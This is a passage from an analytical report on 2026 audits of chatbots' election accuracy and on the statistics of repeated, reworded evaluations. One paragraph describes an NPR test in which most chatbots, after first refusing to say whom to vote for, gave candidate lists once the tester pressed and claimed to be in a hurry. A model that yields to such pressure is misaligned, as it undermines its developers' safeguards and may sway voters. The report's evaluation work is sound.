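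Innovating for the Public Good, another non-profit, commissioned a much larger study from the consultancy Dewey Digital. The non-profit's founder, Gardner (2026), reported the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The study covered 151,872 answers from seven products about 63 close races. The researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions verbatim as prompts. The main error rates come from a sample of October answers.

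Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a test of four chatbots on general news. Its 3,136 prompts, on subjects from foreign affairs to consumer questions, produced 12,542 responses. That is almost exactly four per prompt, so each chatbot evidently answered each prompt once. AI judges graded the responses, after Forum AI had adjusted the judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. For the election questions alone, Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of answers contained at least one factual error.

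States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers only ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, but the researchers used the free consumer versions, as a voter would. They ran one round of tests in September and October 2025 and another in January and February 2026.

In the *Washington Post* article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write guides for addresses in every US county, then checked details such as the congressional district. They analysed just over 3,000 guides, and the US has a little over 3,100 counties, so each address probably went to only one chatbot.

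| Auditor | Dates | Assistants | Access route | Questions | Runs of each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues (ISD) | June 2026 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark | API through the reseller OpenRouter; Muse Spark by hand | 150 ordinary and 50 leading, in two languages | One |
| Gardner (Innovating for the Public Good) | October 2026 sample | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, Google AI Overviews and AI Mode | Partly API | Google autocomplete searches | Not in the announcement |
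| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | Not in the announcement | 3,136 on news topics | One |
| States United | Autumn 2025; early 2026 | ChatGPT, Google AI Overviews | Free consumer versions | Three types in six states, then eight types in three states | Several |
| Schaul and Duncan (*Washington Post*) | Published October 2026 | Six, including ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Alexa+ and Google AI Mode | Apparently consumer products | A voter guide for one address | Apparently one |

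### Why the error rates differ so much

The headline results range from no errors at all to errors in more than a third of answers. Most of the auditors also published separate results for ChatGPT and Claude:

| Auditor | What counted against an answer | All assistants | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Any fault, including an important omission | 29% | 11% | 36% |
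| Gardner, voting logistics | An outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% | about 10% | about 33% |
| Forum AI, all news topics | At least one factual error | about 30% | 9% | 41% |
| States United, 2025 | A verifiable claim that is wrong | 8% | 8% | not tested |
| States United, 2026 | A verifiable claim that is wrong | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Schaul and Duncan | The wrong congressional district | 11% | among the lowest | over 20% |

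Much of the spread comes from the second column. More than half of ISD's 29% consists of answers that were correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. Only 12% of the English answers were outdated or inaccurate, which is close to the 13.9% that Gardner reports for voting logistics under a similar rule. The two results agree much more closely than the headlines suggest, though this may be partly luck, since the teams tested different products with different questions four months apart.

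Gardner gives three other rates, and a newspaper could quote any of the four as "the error rate". About 5.9% of the answers on voting logistics could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Across all questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim.

The *Post*'s figures led to a worse confusion, between missing answers and wrong ones. The chatbots named no congressional district in 48% of guides, and when they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time. About 11% of all guides therefore gave a wrong district, and 41% gave the right one. In *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, published on the website Futurism, Wilkins (2026) reported the 48% and 22% figures correctly in the body, but the line under the headline reads "A nearly 48-percent error rate." ChatGPT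 was among the chatbots that gave a wrong district least often, because it usually gave none.

Forum AI opened its announcement by reporting a 90% chance of a flawed answer on the midterms, counting any factual error, partisan lean or citation of a foreign state-controlled outlet as a flaw. The relevant figure here is the 36% for factual errors. Forum AI's election questions also go well beyond voting rules, covering subjects such as public opinion, Iran and the economy.

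### States United's fall to zero

The study that reported the 0% result had found errors in 7% of Google's answers and 8% of ChatGPT's a few months earlier. States United presents the change as a real improvement but cautions that accurate answers were often incomplete. When asked who was running for governor, for instance, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 89% of its answers. Under ISD's rule, most of those answers would probably have counted as faults.

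Halfway through the second round, around 2 February 2026, Google also began answering election questions with a bare list of links instead of a written summary. All 79 answers from one of the three test conditions, a Google account with a history of reading election-sceptical sites, came in this form, as did many of the others. A list of links can't give a wrong deadline, so at most 323 of the 402 answers could have contained an error. With no errors in 323 independent answers, the upper 95% limit on the true error rate is about 3/323, or just under 1%.

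But the answers weren't independent. The first round asked three questions in six states, which makes 18 combinations, so the 216 Google answers average 12 per combination. If Google got one combination wrong every time, that would account for 12 of its 15 errors. The second round dropped three of the six states and added new questions, so the errors might have disappeared because the researchers stopped asking about the states where they occurred. Comparing the two rounds on only the three original questions in the three remaining states would test this, and States United already has the data.

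The study also repeated its questions, which none of the other announcements mentions doing. Its percentages for candidates for governor are consistent with 18 ChatGPT answers, six for each state, and nine Google summaries. States United could publish how often the same question got a right answer one day and a wrong one the next, which would help readers interpret the single-run audits.

The organisation's explanation of why Google changed the format is less well supported. The researchers asked Google AI, which replied that the aims included fewer hallucinations and a product that was easier to make money from. The report presents this reply as an acknowledgement of commercial motives. However, a chatbot has no special knowledge of its vendor's decisions, so its reply is very weak evidence about them.

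In a 2024 test reported in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, experts rated about half of 130 answers inaccurate. Including this result would make the fall look even steeper, but the test used different models, questions and graders, so the true trend could have almost any slope.

### How far the rankings agree

The ranking of ChatGPT above Claude varies much less between auditors than the error rates do. Claude's error rate was more than three times ChatGPT's in the ISD, Innovating for the Public Good and Forum AI results, although the three auditors counted different things.

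de la Fuente and colleagues and Forum AI have four assistants in common, so their rankings can be set side by side:

| | Complete and accurate (ISD, English) | No factual error (Forum AI) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 89% | 91% |
| Gemini | 84% | 75% |
| Grok | 66% | 57% |
| Claude | 64% | 59% |

The auditors agree on the order of five of the six possible pairs among the four assistants. They disagree only about Claude and Grok, which are 2 points apart in both tests. This much agreement could be chance, since a random ranking would match the other on at least five pairs one time in six. The size of the gaps is better evidence, because chance is very unlikely to put Claude 32 points behind ChatGPT on more than 3,000 prompts.

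ChatGPT's first place is less certain than its lead over Claude. Gardner gives separate rates for only three of the seven products, about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT. If every product supplied the same number of answers, the overall average of 13.9% means that the seven rates add up to about 97 percentage points. Subtracting the three known rates leaves about 29 points for Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two search products, an average of about 7%, so at least one of these four would have done better than ChatGPT. On the same assumption, Claude and Copilot, which produced three-quarters of the clear errors, would have had an average clear-error rate of about 13%, compared with about 2% for the other five.

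The *Post*'s test fits the pattern only superficially. Schaul and Duncan found that Claude and Alexa+ gave the wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity gave wrong districts least often because they usually didn't name one. ChatGPT may be no better than Claude at identifying districts, but a voter is usually better off with no district than with the wrong one. Its lower error rate therefore counts in its favour if the measurand is misinformation, but hardly at all if it is knowledge.

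ISD's own leading questions produced yet another ranking of the models. Its analysts had a language model grade these answers and checked 5% by hand. All six models refuted most of the false claims (91% overall in English), and only 4 of 300 English answers endorsed one. Grok, a distant third on ordinary questions, had a perfect score. Gemini, second on ordinary questions, gave no clear verdict 18% of the time and finished last among the five models ISD tested through the API. The auditor, models and month were the same for both sets of questions, so the kind of question must explain the reversal.

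ISD cites a Brennan Center for Justice brief for similar findings on false claims. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the brief, shortly after the brief appeared in August. ISD's finding also helps reconcile the midterm audits with NewsGuard's August 2025 results, in which Claude repeated fewer false claims than any other chatbot. Claude can be good at rejecting a well-known falsehood and still give the wrong registration deadline for Michigan. The evidence for ChatGPT's lead concerns tasks like giving the correct deadline.

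### What 150 questions can show

ISD's sample is small enough for its precision to matter. Each model answered 150 ordinary questions in English. GPT-5.5's 89.3% is 134 complete and accurate answers, Gemini's 84% is 126 and Sonnet's 64% is 96. For two independent samples, the standard error of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is

√(0.893 × 0.107/150 + 0.840 × 0.160/150) = 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points.

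The gap is 5.3 points, or 1.4 standard errors, so on this calculation it could easily be chance. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Sonnet is 25.3 points with a standard error of 4.7, or more than five standard errors.

The calculation treats the two samples as independent, although both models answered the same 150 questions. GPT-5.5 fell short on 16 of them and Gemini on 24. If Gemini's 24 include all of GPT-5.5's 16, the models differ on only eight questions, all in GPT-5.5's favour, and the standard error of the gap falls to 1.8 points. If the two sets of failures don't overlap, it is 4.2 points. Whether the gap is statistically significant therefore depends on the overlap, which ISD hasn't published. Some overlap is likely, because nearly every model fell short on several of the same questions. ISD offers its full dataset to researchers on request, so they could check this quickly.

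The questions are also clustered, with 15 for each of ten states, and a model that has missed a change in Ohio's law may get several Ohio questions wrong for the same reason. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions per cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a cluster. With *m* = 15 and *ρ* = 0.1, the variance is multiplied by 2.4, and the standard error of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Sonnet rises from 4.7 to 7.2 points. The gap is still 3.5 standard errors, and would fall below two only if *ρ* exceeded about 0.45.

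A state that is equally hard for both models doesn't affect the comparison, so the relevant correlation is in the gap between their scores. That gap probably varies by state. The gap between the best and worst models was 23 points in Arizona, 53 in Ohio and 60 in North Carolina, in figures that appear to combine the two languages. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. In Arizona, every model except Gemini gave an outdated deadline for fixing a mismatched signature, five business days after the election instead of the five calendar days in the 2026 rule. They suspect that the current rule was hard for any model to find. In Ohio and North Carolina, only some models handled complicated rules well.

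The prompts also cluster by question. Seven of the 15 questions are the same in every state apart from the state's name or small changes of wording, so 70 of the 150 prompts are seven questions asked ten times. A model that makes one mistaken assumption, such as that anyone may return another voter's ballot, can therefore lose several points.

These standard errors don't cover states outside the ten or differences between graders. ISD chose its states partly because their rules had recently changed or were the subject of lawsuits, and warned that its results describe these riskier conditions rather than the whole country. Its analysts independently reviewed 300 answers to check consistency, but ISD didn't report how often the two sets of grades matched.

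In Spanish, the gap between the top two models is clear, at around 20 points or about four standard errors. GPT-5.5's rate of complete and accurate answers fell by 7 points to 82%, while Gemini's fell by more than 20, to between 60% and 64%. Across all models, the rate fell from 71% to 55%, mainly because Spanish answers left out more details. Gardner found a different problem in Spanish, where 32% of voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An auditor who excludes such cases from the denominator would miss this problem.

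### The dispute over the developer interface

Agreement among auditors is weak evidence if it results from a questionable choice they all made, such as testing a chatbot through its API. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covered the Innovating for the Public Good study for NPR. According to a summary of that story, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said that the researchers had done part of the work through the API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The non-profit replied that a separate internal comparison had found Claude's API and web answers comparable.

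Anthropic's point is fair, and ISD lists the same weakness among its own limitations. The reply is also relevant evidence, but it would be much stronger with numbers, since "comparable" could mean a difference of 1 point or of 10. The date of the comparison matters too. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026), Claude was expected to gain state-based answers on polling places and identification later in October. A comparison made before that launch couldn't show the feature's effect.

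Even so, the API seems unlikely to explain most of the gap. ISD tested GPT-5.5 and Sonnet through the same reseller, so neither had whatever its vendor adds in the app. API access could explain all 25 points only if Anthropic's additions helped Claude by 25 points more than OpenAI's helped ChatGPT. Claude also did badly in the *Post*'s test, which apparently used the consumer products.

If the API hurts one model more than another, web search is the most plausible reason. In ISD's test, when answers to ordinary questions cited no sources, probably because the model hadn't searched, only a third were complete. Sonnet's score would suffer if it searched less often through the API than in the app. But ISD reports, in a passage on the leading questions, that roughly 3% of English answers had no citation. If the rate was similar for ordinary questions, that would be 27 answers across all six models.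 Even if all of them came from Sonnet, they would explain less than half of its gap with GPT-5.5. Missing searches could matter more in Spanish, where one answer in six had no link. ISD logged whether each API model had searched, so it could check this directly.

### Other choices that could favour ChatGPT

The choice of model within each brand may matter more than the access route. ISD tested what it took to be each vendor's free default, which for Anthropic was Sonnet 4.6. A subscriber with access to a stronger Claude model might see fewer errors. For OpenAI, ISD tested GPT-5.5, whose answers cost an average of 17.5 cents each, the most of the five API models and ten times as much as DeepSeek's. If the free ChatGPT app gives the model less time to reason than the API did, ISD's result overstates the app's reliability. The other two auditors' announcements give only product names, so it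 is hard to know which Claude and ChatGPT models they compared.

Answer length can also distort a comparison. Forum AI counted an answer as faulty if it contained at least one error, which penalises assistants that say more. If every factual claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with five claims has a 10% chance of containing an error and an answer with 26 claims has a 41% chance. Those figures are close to the actual results for ChatGPT and Claude, although a fivefold difference in the number of claims seems too large to be the whole explanation. ISD's rule tends to favour longer answers, because they are less likely to leave something out. ChatGPT came first under both rules, so length alone can't explain its lead, and the agreement is more convincing here because the auditors' methods differed.

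Forum AI's judges are harder to assess. They agreed with the experts 86% of the time, and the 14% disagreement rate is higher than ChatGPT's error rate of 9%. If the judges had wrongly flagged 14% of sound answers, no chatbot could have had an error rate below 14%, so their mistakes must be uneven. They may miss real errors more often than they flag sound answers, or the disagreements may mostly concern neutrality and sources. To compare chatbots fairly, a reader would need to know how often the judges missed inaccuracies and how often they flagged accurate answers for each chatbot.

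The audits also overlap in subject matter, since all three drew on US politics in 2026. But Claude's errors do not seem confined to voting. Forum AI found errors in 43% of Claude's answers on finance and markets, slightly above its overall rate. These rates do not measure how often people encounter such errors. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of conversations in a one-week sample were specifically about elections or voting, so the one-in-three rate describes a small part of what people use Claude for.

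Together, the audits are fairly strong evidence that ChatGPT answered detailed questions on voting and news better than Claude between spring and autumn 2026, at least in the versions the auditors tested. They don't establish how large the difference was, or whether ChatGPT did better than Gemini.

### Changes after the auditors called

The vendors' other replies were mostly about fixes. Microsoft told NPR it had improved Copilot's answers on elections, according to Bot Mutiny. Amazon told the *Post* it had found the cause of Alexa's errors and paused its voter guides. Schaul and Duncan noticed that ChatGPT seemed to handle requests for voter guides differently after they contacted OpenAI.

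On 20 October, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT was using voting information from Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles it with election officials. ISD had tested GPT-5.5 through the API four months earlier. The October sample from Innovating for the Public Good may include answers from both before and after the change. If ChatGPT's rate in that sample had differed sharply from ISD's, nobody could have told whether the difference came from the auditors or the product.

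NPR also tested whether five chatbots would tell users whom to vote for in New York races, rather than whether their answers were factually accurate. The tester posed as a liberal, an independent or a conservative voter. All five chatbots refused at first. After two or three prompts, in some of which the tester claimed to be in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and conservative voters a list of candidates. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to elicit a particular response and didn't represent ordinary use. Anthropic said that Claude based its two lists on the criteria in the prompts, and that the company had since updated the default instructions in its app. An auditor checking accuracy might accept Grok's refusal followed by a list, provided the candidates were real and their positions correct.

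### Planned comparisons by government institutes

Government testing bodies have tried this kind of comparison deliberately. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in November 2024 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. For its first joint exercise, the US, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, ability in several languages and "closed-domain" hallucinations, which are claims that a supplied text does not support.

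Llama's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public, so each institute could run an identical copy that no vendor would alter during the test. None of the midterm auditors could do this with ChatGPT or Claude. Identical copies remove one large source of disagreement, but each laboratory still has to choose how to word the prompts, how much randomness to allow in the answers and how precisely to store the weights. Any of these choices can change a score.

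The second exercise, in February 2025, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including French and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. It covered safeguards against harms such as privacy violations and crime, so its scores do not measure factual reliability. However, its lessons about grading also apply to factual audits. The institutes used both an AI judge and human annotators, and found that the judge was more reliable in some languages than in others. They recommended translations that suit the local culture, more thorough testing of the judge's instructions and clearer guidelines for the annotators. ISD's and the EBU's multilingual results also depend on the quality of translation and grading.

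The network's third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The participants focused more on problems with the testing methods than on the models' scores.

The midterm auditors could still hold a small auditor round without running new tests. ISD has saved 300 English answers that GPT-5.5 and Sonnet gave to ordinary questions. Forum AI's judges and Dewey Digital's researchers could grade those answers by their own rules.

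## Experiments that repeat and reword the same question

If an assistant gives one voter the wrong deadline, an audit that asks each question only once cannot show whether the assistant would give the next ten voters the same answer. Other researchers have measured this consistency by repeating the same question many times or by rewording it.

### Why identical questions get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "Tuesday" has a probability of 70% and "Monday" 30%, about three users in ten will read "Monday". Each token depends on the ones before it, so two answers that at first differ by one word can become very different as they continue.

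A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses each token. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, yet repeating a question still often produces different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this variation to arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A vendor's server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. This changes the probabilities very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the change can alter which one is more probable, so an answer may depend on how busy the server was.

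The company gave an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so this difference alone would not affect an error rate. When the engineers replaced the calculations that depended on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The fix increased the time for a test on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42.

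LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, based on this work, for the serving software SGLang. Only a server's operator can turn it on, so it doesn't help an auditor of ChatGPT or Claude. The number and type of chips also affect a model's output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), especially for reasoning models, in which an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

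Variation at temperature zero can be large on harder tasks. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted the legal issues from 50 court judgments at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. Agreement between two runs of the model was 78%, compared with 88% between two human experts. For the citations attached to those issues, agreement was 73% between runs and 97% between experts.

Some products also switch between models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT had a router that sent some questions to a fast model and others to a slower reasoning model. Two users of the same product could therefore get answers of different quality to the same question. Outsiders often can't see which model replied, so they can't easily measure how much routing adds to the variation in error rates.

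Web search adds more variation. The model generates its search terms by the same random process as its answer, so the search may return different pages when the question is repeated.

### How much retrieval varies

Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, tested a deployed system that answers questions about product documentation. They ran 739 questions ten times each without changing the model, the documents or the settings. The system found the right page in at least one run for 69.4% of questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. On average, a single run found it for 61.5%.

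A language model then compared every pair of answers to the same question and judged that 8,092 of the 33,255 pairs, or 24%, did not convey the same answer. For each of these pairs, Gupta and colleagues found the first step where the two runs differed. In 43.9% of them, the runs first differed in their searches, most often because the system had launched a different number of searches at the start. In another 18%, the runs followed the same steps and differed only in the final text, yet the two answers in 185 of those pairs contradicted each other on the facts. These percentages are approximate because they depend on chosen thresholds and on an AI judge.

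The largest study of a public product is an audit of Reddit Answers, which searches Reddit's discussions and summarises them. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, took 10,000 queries from real posts, half from ten large communities and half from ten smaller ones. They submitted each query three times, about five hours apart, and compared the results. Overlap in the table is the number of sources that two answers share, divided by the total number of distinct sources across the two answers.

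| | Large communities | Smaller communities |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of runs with identical sources | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| Queries with identical sources in all three runs | 27.2% | 11.6% |
| Median overlap of sources | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Similarity of the answer texts (1 = identical) | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Near-identical text when the sources were identical | 89.6% | 74.8% |

Most pairs of runs used different sources, yet the answers read much alike. For comparison, answers to different questions from the same community had a similarity of only 0.33. When the sources differed, the texts were almost never near-identical. More than nine in ten of the pairs with different text also had different sources, but Goyal and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that essentially all the variation comes from retrieval. The same sources led to noticeably different text in a tenth of cases for the large communities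 and a quarter for the smaller ones. A cache of saved answers would produce a similar pattern, although Goyal and colleagues say that the system generates a new answer for each submission.

The audit did not check whether the answers were correct, and similar text is weak evidence that two answers agree on a fact. "Five business days" and "five calendar days" would score as almost identical in text similarity, but only one is the deadline for fixing a ballot signature in Arizona.

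Answers to open-ended research tasks vary far more. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026), ten reports written from the same prompt had a median overlap of just over 0.01 for the web addresses they cited and 0.12 for the people, organisations and other entities they named. The result comes from only one prompt, but it suggests that an auditor who checks the citations in one report learns little about those in the next.

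Changes on the web seem to explain little of this variation over short periods. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sent the same shopping queries to Perplexity, SearchGPT and Gemini daily and at ten-minute intervals. The citations varied substantially, although the content of the cited pages was largely stable when checked.

### What rewording changes

In most of these experiments, the average score is much steadier than the individual answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on two factual benchmarks (1,129 questions from SimpleQA and 511 from TruthfulQA) and two mathematical ones (989 and 152 questions). A language model reworded each question in several ways, and automatic checks discarded any version that seemed to change the meaning. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs of original and reworded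 questions and confirmed that 92% to 98% had the same meaning, depending on the benchmark.

Rewording the questions typically changed average accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right with the original wording and 37.4% across all wordings. But on 14% of the questions, its result on the original wording (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed from its most common result across the wordings. On 30% of the questions, at least two wordings led to different results. The average hardly changed because about as many questions went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

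Wording may not have caused all of these changes. The researchers used temperature zero to exclude random variation, but the Feynman experiment shows that this isn't always enough. Submitting the original wording several times would have shown how many results change even when the wording stays the same. The newest models in the study were GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, and larger Qwen 3 models were more consistent than smaller ones, so current models may well be more consistent too.

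Other experiments have found both larger and smaller effects:

- In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), people rewrote the questions put to models that could look things up. Accuracy fell in all three runs, by more than the variation between runs. Rewording may matter more for such systems because different words can retrieve different documents.
- *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable shift in four models' behaviour across 262 reworded prompts. It tested what the models chose to deal with first in a given situation, rather than whether they got facts right.
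- *perturber* (2026), which presents a tool for rewriting test questions, warns that a free paraphrase can also improve accuracy. A clumsy original question may simply become clearer.

A common robustness score misses changes on individual questions when they cancel out. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on tasks such as web research and customer service, with five runs and five paraphrases per task. They measure robustness to wording as accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. GPT-4.1's SimpleQA results would give 37.4/38.3, or 0.98, which looks almost perfect despite the changes on individual questions.

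### Question order and user persona

There is less evidence on the effects of order and persona. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which small changes to the order of the answer options moved models by up to eight places in the rankings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Most factual audits use open questions, which have no options to reorder. Starting a new session for each question keeps earlier questions from influencing later answers, provided that the assistant's memory is off.

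Auditors also have to decide what their questions reveal about the user. Goyal and colleagues removed details such as age and sex from their queries unless the question depended on them, because earlier work had found that these details can alter both retrieval and answers. This makes the experiment cleaner, but the results describe a user who reveals nothing personal. NPR's tester posed as both a liberal and a conservative, and got different lists of candidates. Neither study measured how a persona affects the factual error rate. An auditor could measure this by repeating a sample of the questions with a sentence about the user added.

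Such a test would need repeated runs because the effect may be small. *Scientific Agents* (2026) gave the assistant, rather than the user, a professional profile and compared its accuracy with a baseline on 280 questions. Three runs of the same comparison gave differences of +1.8, 0.0 and +0.4 percentage points. A researcher who stopped after the first run might have reported an improvement.

### The variance of an average error rate

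Suppose an auditor draws *Q* questions at random from a large pool, runs each one *K* times and averages the results. Each question has its own probability *p* of getting a wrong answer, perhaps 0.01 for an easy question and 0.9 for a trick question. Over *K* runs, a question's observed share of wrong answers differs from *p* by chance, with variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*K*.

Let *b* be the variance of *p* from question to question, and *w* the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the questions. These are the between-question and within-question variances. One question's observed share then has a total variance of *b* + *w*/*K*, and averaging over *Q* independent questions divides this by *Q*:

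variance of the average error rate = (*b* + *w*/*K*)/*Q*

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out this reasoning for AI tests, borrowing from the statistics of experiments in other sciences. Take *b* = 0.08, *w* = 0.0475 and *Q* = 200. The two variances add up to 0.1275, which is 0.15 × 0.85, so these numbers describe an assistant with an error rate of 15%. The standard error is the square root of the variance:

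- With one run per question, it is √(0.1275/200), or 2.5 percentage points.
- With five runs, it is √((0.08 + 0.0095)/200), or 2.1 points.
- With any number of runs, it never falls below √(0.08/200), or 2.0 points.

With more runs, the auditor can measure more precisely how the assistant does on these 200 questions, but still can't tell whether the 200 happened to be easier or harder than the rest of the pool.

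An auditor can estimate *w* by running each question twice. The chance that one run is right and the other wrong is 2*p*(1 − *p*), so *w* is half the share of questions on which the two verdicts disagree. A *w* of 0.0475 means disagreement on 9.5% of questions. An inconsistent grader will cause some of that disagreement.

In practice, *w* depends on the task. For 18.5% of the questions in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the system sometimes found the right page and sometimes missed it. Their published rates imply that *w* was at most about 0.05, out of a total variance of 0.24, so most of the variance came from differences between questions. Miller's example assumes that every *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which makes *w* twice as large as *b*. A second run then cuts the variance by a third, compared with under a fifth in the example above.

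Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get rid of *w*, because this can move the variation into *b*, where repetition can't reduce it. In his true-or-false example, a question that the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one that it always gets right, a 40% question becomes one that it always gets wrong, and the between-question variance triples. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. An auditor who wants to know what users see should leave the product's settings alone.

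### How to spend a fixed budget

If an auditor can afford 1,000 runs, the same values of *b* and *w* give:

| Questions | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1.4 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.9 points |

For a given number of runs, asking as many different questions as possible is always best. But each new question also needs a reference answer, which can take an expert far longer than submitting the question again. Suppose preparing a question takes *c* times as much work as running it once and grading the reply. For a given amount of total work, the standard error is then smallest when *K* is about √(*c* × *w*/*b*). If *c* is 20, *K* is about 3.4, so three or four runs per question make sense. In the EBU study, a journalist could need hours to check one reply, so *c* may have been close to 1 and a single run of each question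 was probably the right choice.

Even then, an auditor should repeat some questions. An audit with one run per question gives a valid standard error for the average, but it can't separate *b* from *w*. Running 100 randomly chosen questions a second time would give a rough estimate of both.

### Adding wording to the formula

An auditor may put the same instruction before every question, as the EBU did when it asked assistants to use a particular broadcaster's reporting. If that instruction raises the error rate by 2 points, the increase stays at 2 points whether the audit has 200 questions or 20,000. The phrasing of individual questions may raise the error rate on some and lower it on others, so its effects tend to average out over many questions.

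Messing's variance formula allows for both. Leaving out the temperature terms, which don't apply when the vendor fixes the temperature, it is

variance = *d*/*Q* + *t*/*V* + *u*/(*QV*) + *w*/(*QVK*)

where *V* is the number of wordings and *K* is now the number of runs of each question in each wording. The term *d* is the variance between questions that remains under any wording, *t* is the variance due to a wording's effect on all questions at once, and *u* is the variance due to its effects on particular questions.

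Suppose that the earlier between-question variance of 0.08 consists of 0.06 for *d* and 0.02 for *u*, and that *t* is 0.0001, a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the auditor asks 200 questions in one wording and runs each five times, the standard error is 2.3 points. If the auditor instead uses the same 1,000 runs to ask each question once in each of five wordings, the standard error falls to 2.0 points. With a single wording, it could not fall below 1 point, however many questions the auditor asked. Using extra runs for new wordings is therefore usually better than using them for identical repeats, as long as the reference answer fits every wording.

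Messing reached a similar conclusion on a pool of 200 MMLU questions. Adding questions helped most at first. Once all 200 were in use, extra wordings continued to reduce the error, while running a single prompt three times wasted two-thirds of the calls. At equal cost, the best designs had half the error of the standard one. Wording on its own made up only 0.5% of the variance, but that part doesn't shrink as the number of questions grows. With 200 questions in one wording, the other 99.5% shrinks by a factor of about 200, to roughly the same size.

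Messing estimates that a pilot of 180 calls (30 questions, two wordings of each, and three runs of each wording) can identify the largest of these components for less than a dollar. This covers only the calls, so an auditor who uses human graders would pay much more.

### From the questions asked to the questions people ask

The formulas so far assume that the auditor wants to draw conclusions about a larger pool of questions. Sometimes the questions in the audit are the whole subject. If an auditor asks for the voter registration deadline in every US state, there are no other states to generalise to. The between-question variance then drops out, and the standard error is √(*w*/(*QK*)). For the 200 questions in the earlier example, the two claims have very different standard errors:

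| | One run | Five runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The error rate on these 200 questions" | 1.5 points | 0.7 points | 0 |
| "The error rate on questions like these" | 2.5 points | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |

NIST's *New Report* (2026), which summarises the US standards agency's publication NIST AI 800-3, calls these two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. NIST analysed 22 models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In such a pair, one model did better on this test, but we don't yet know whether it would do better on another test of the same kind.

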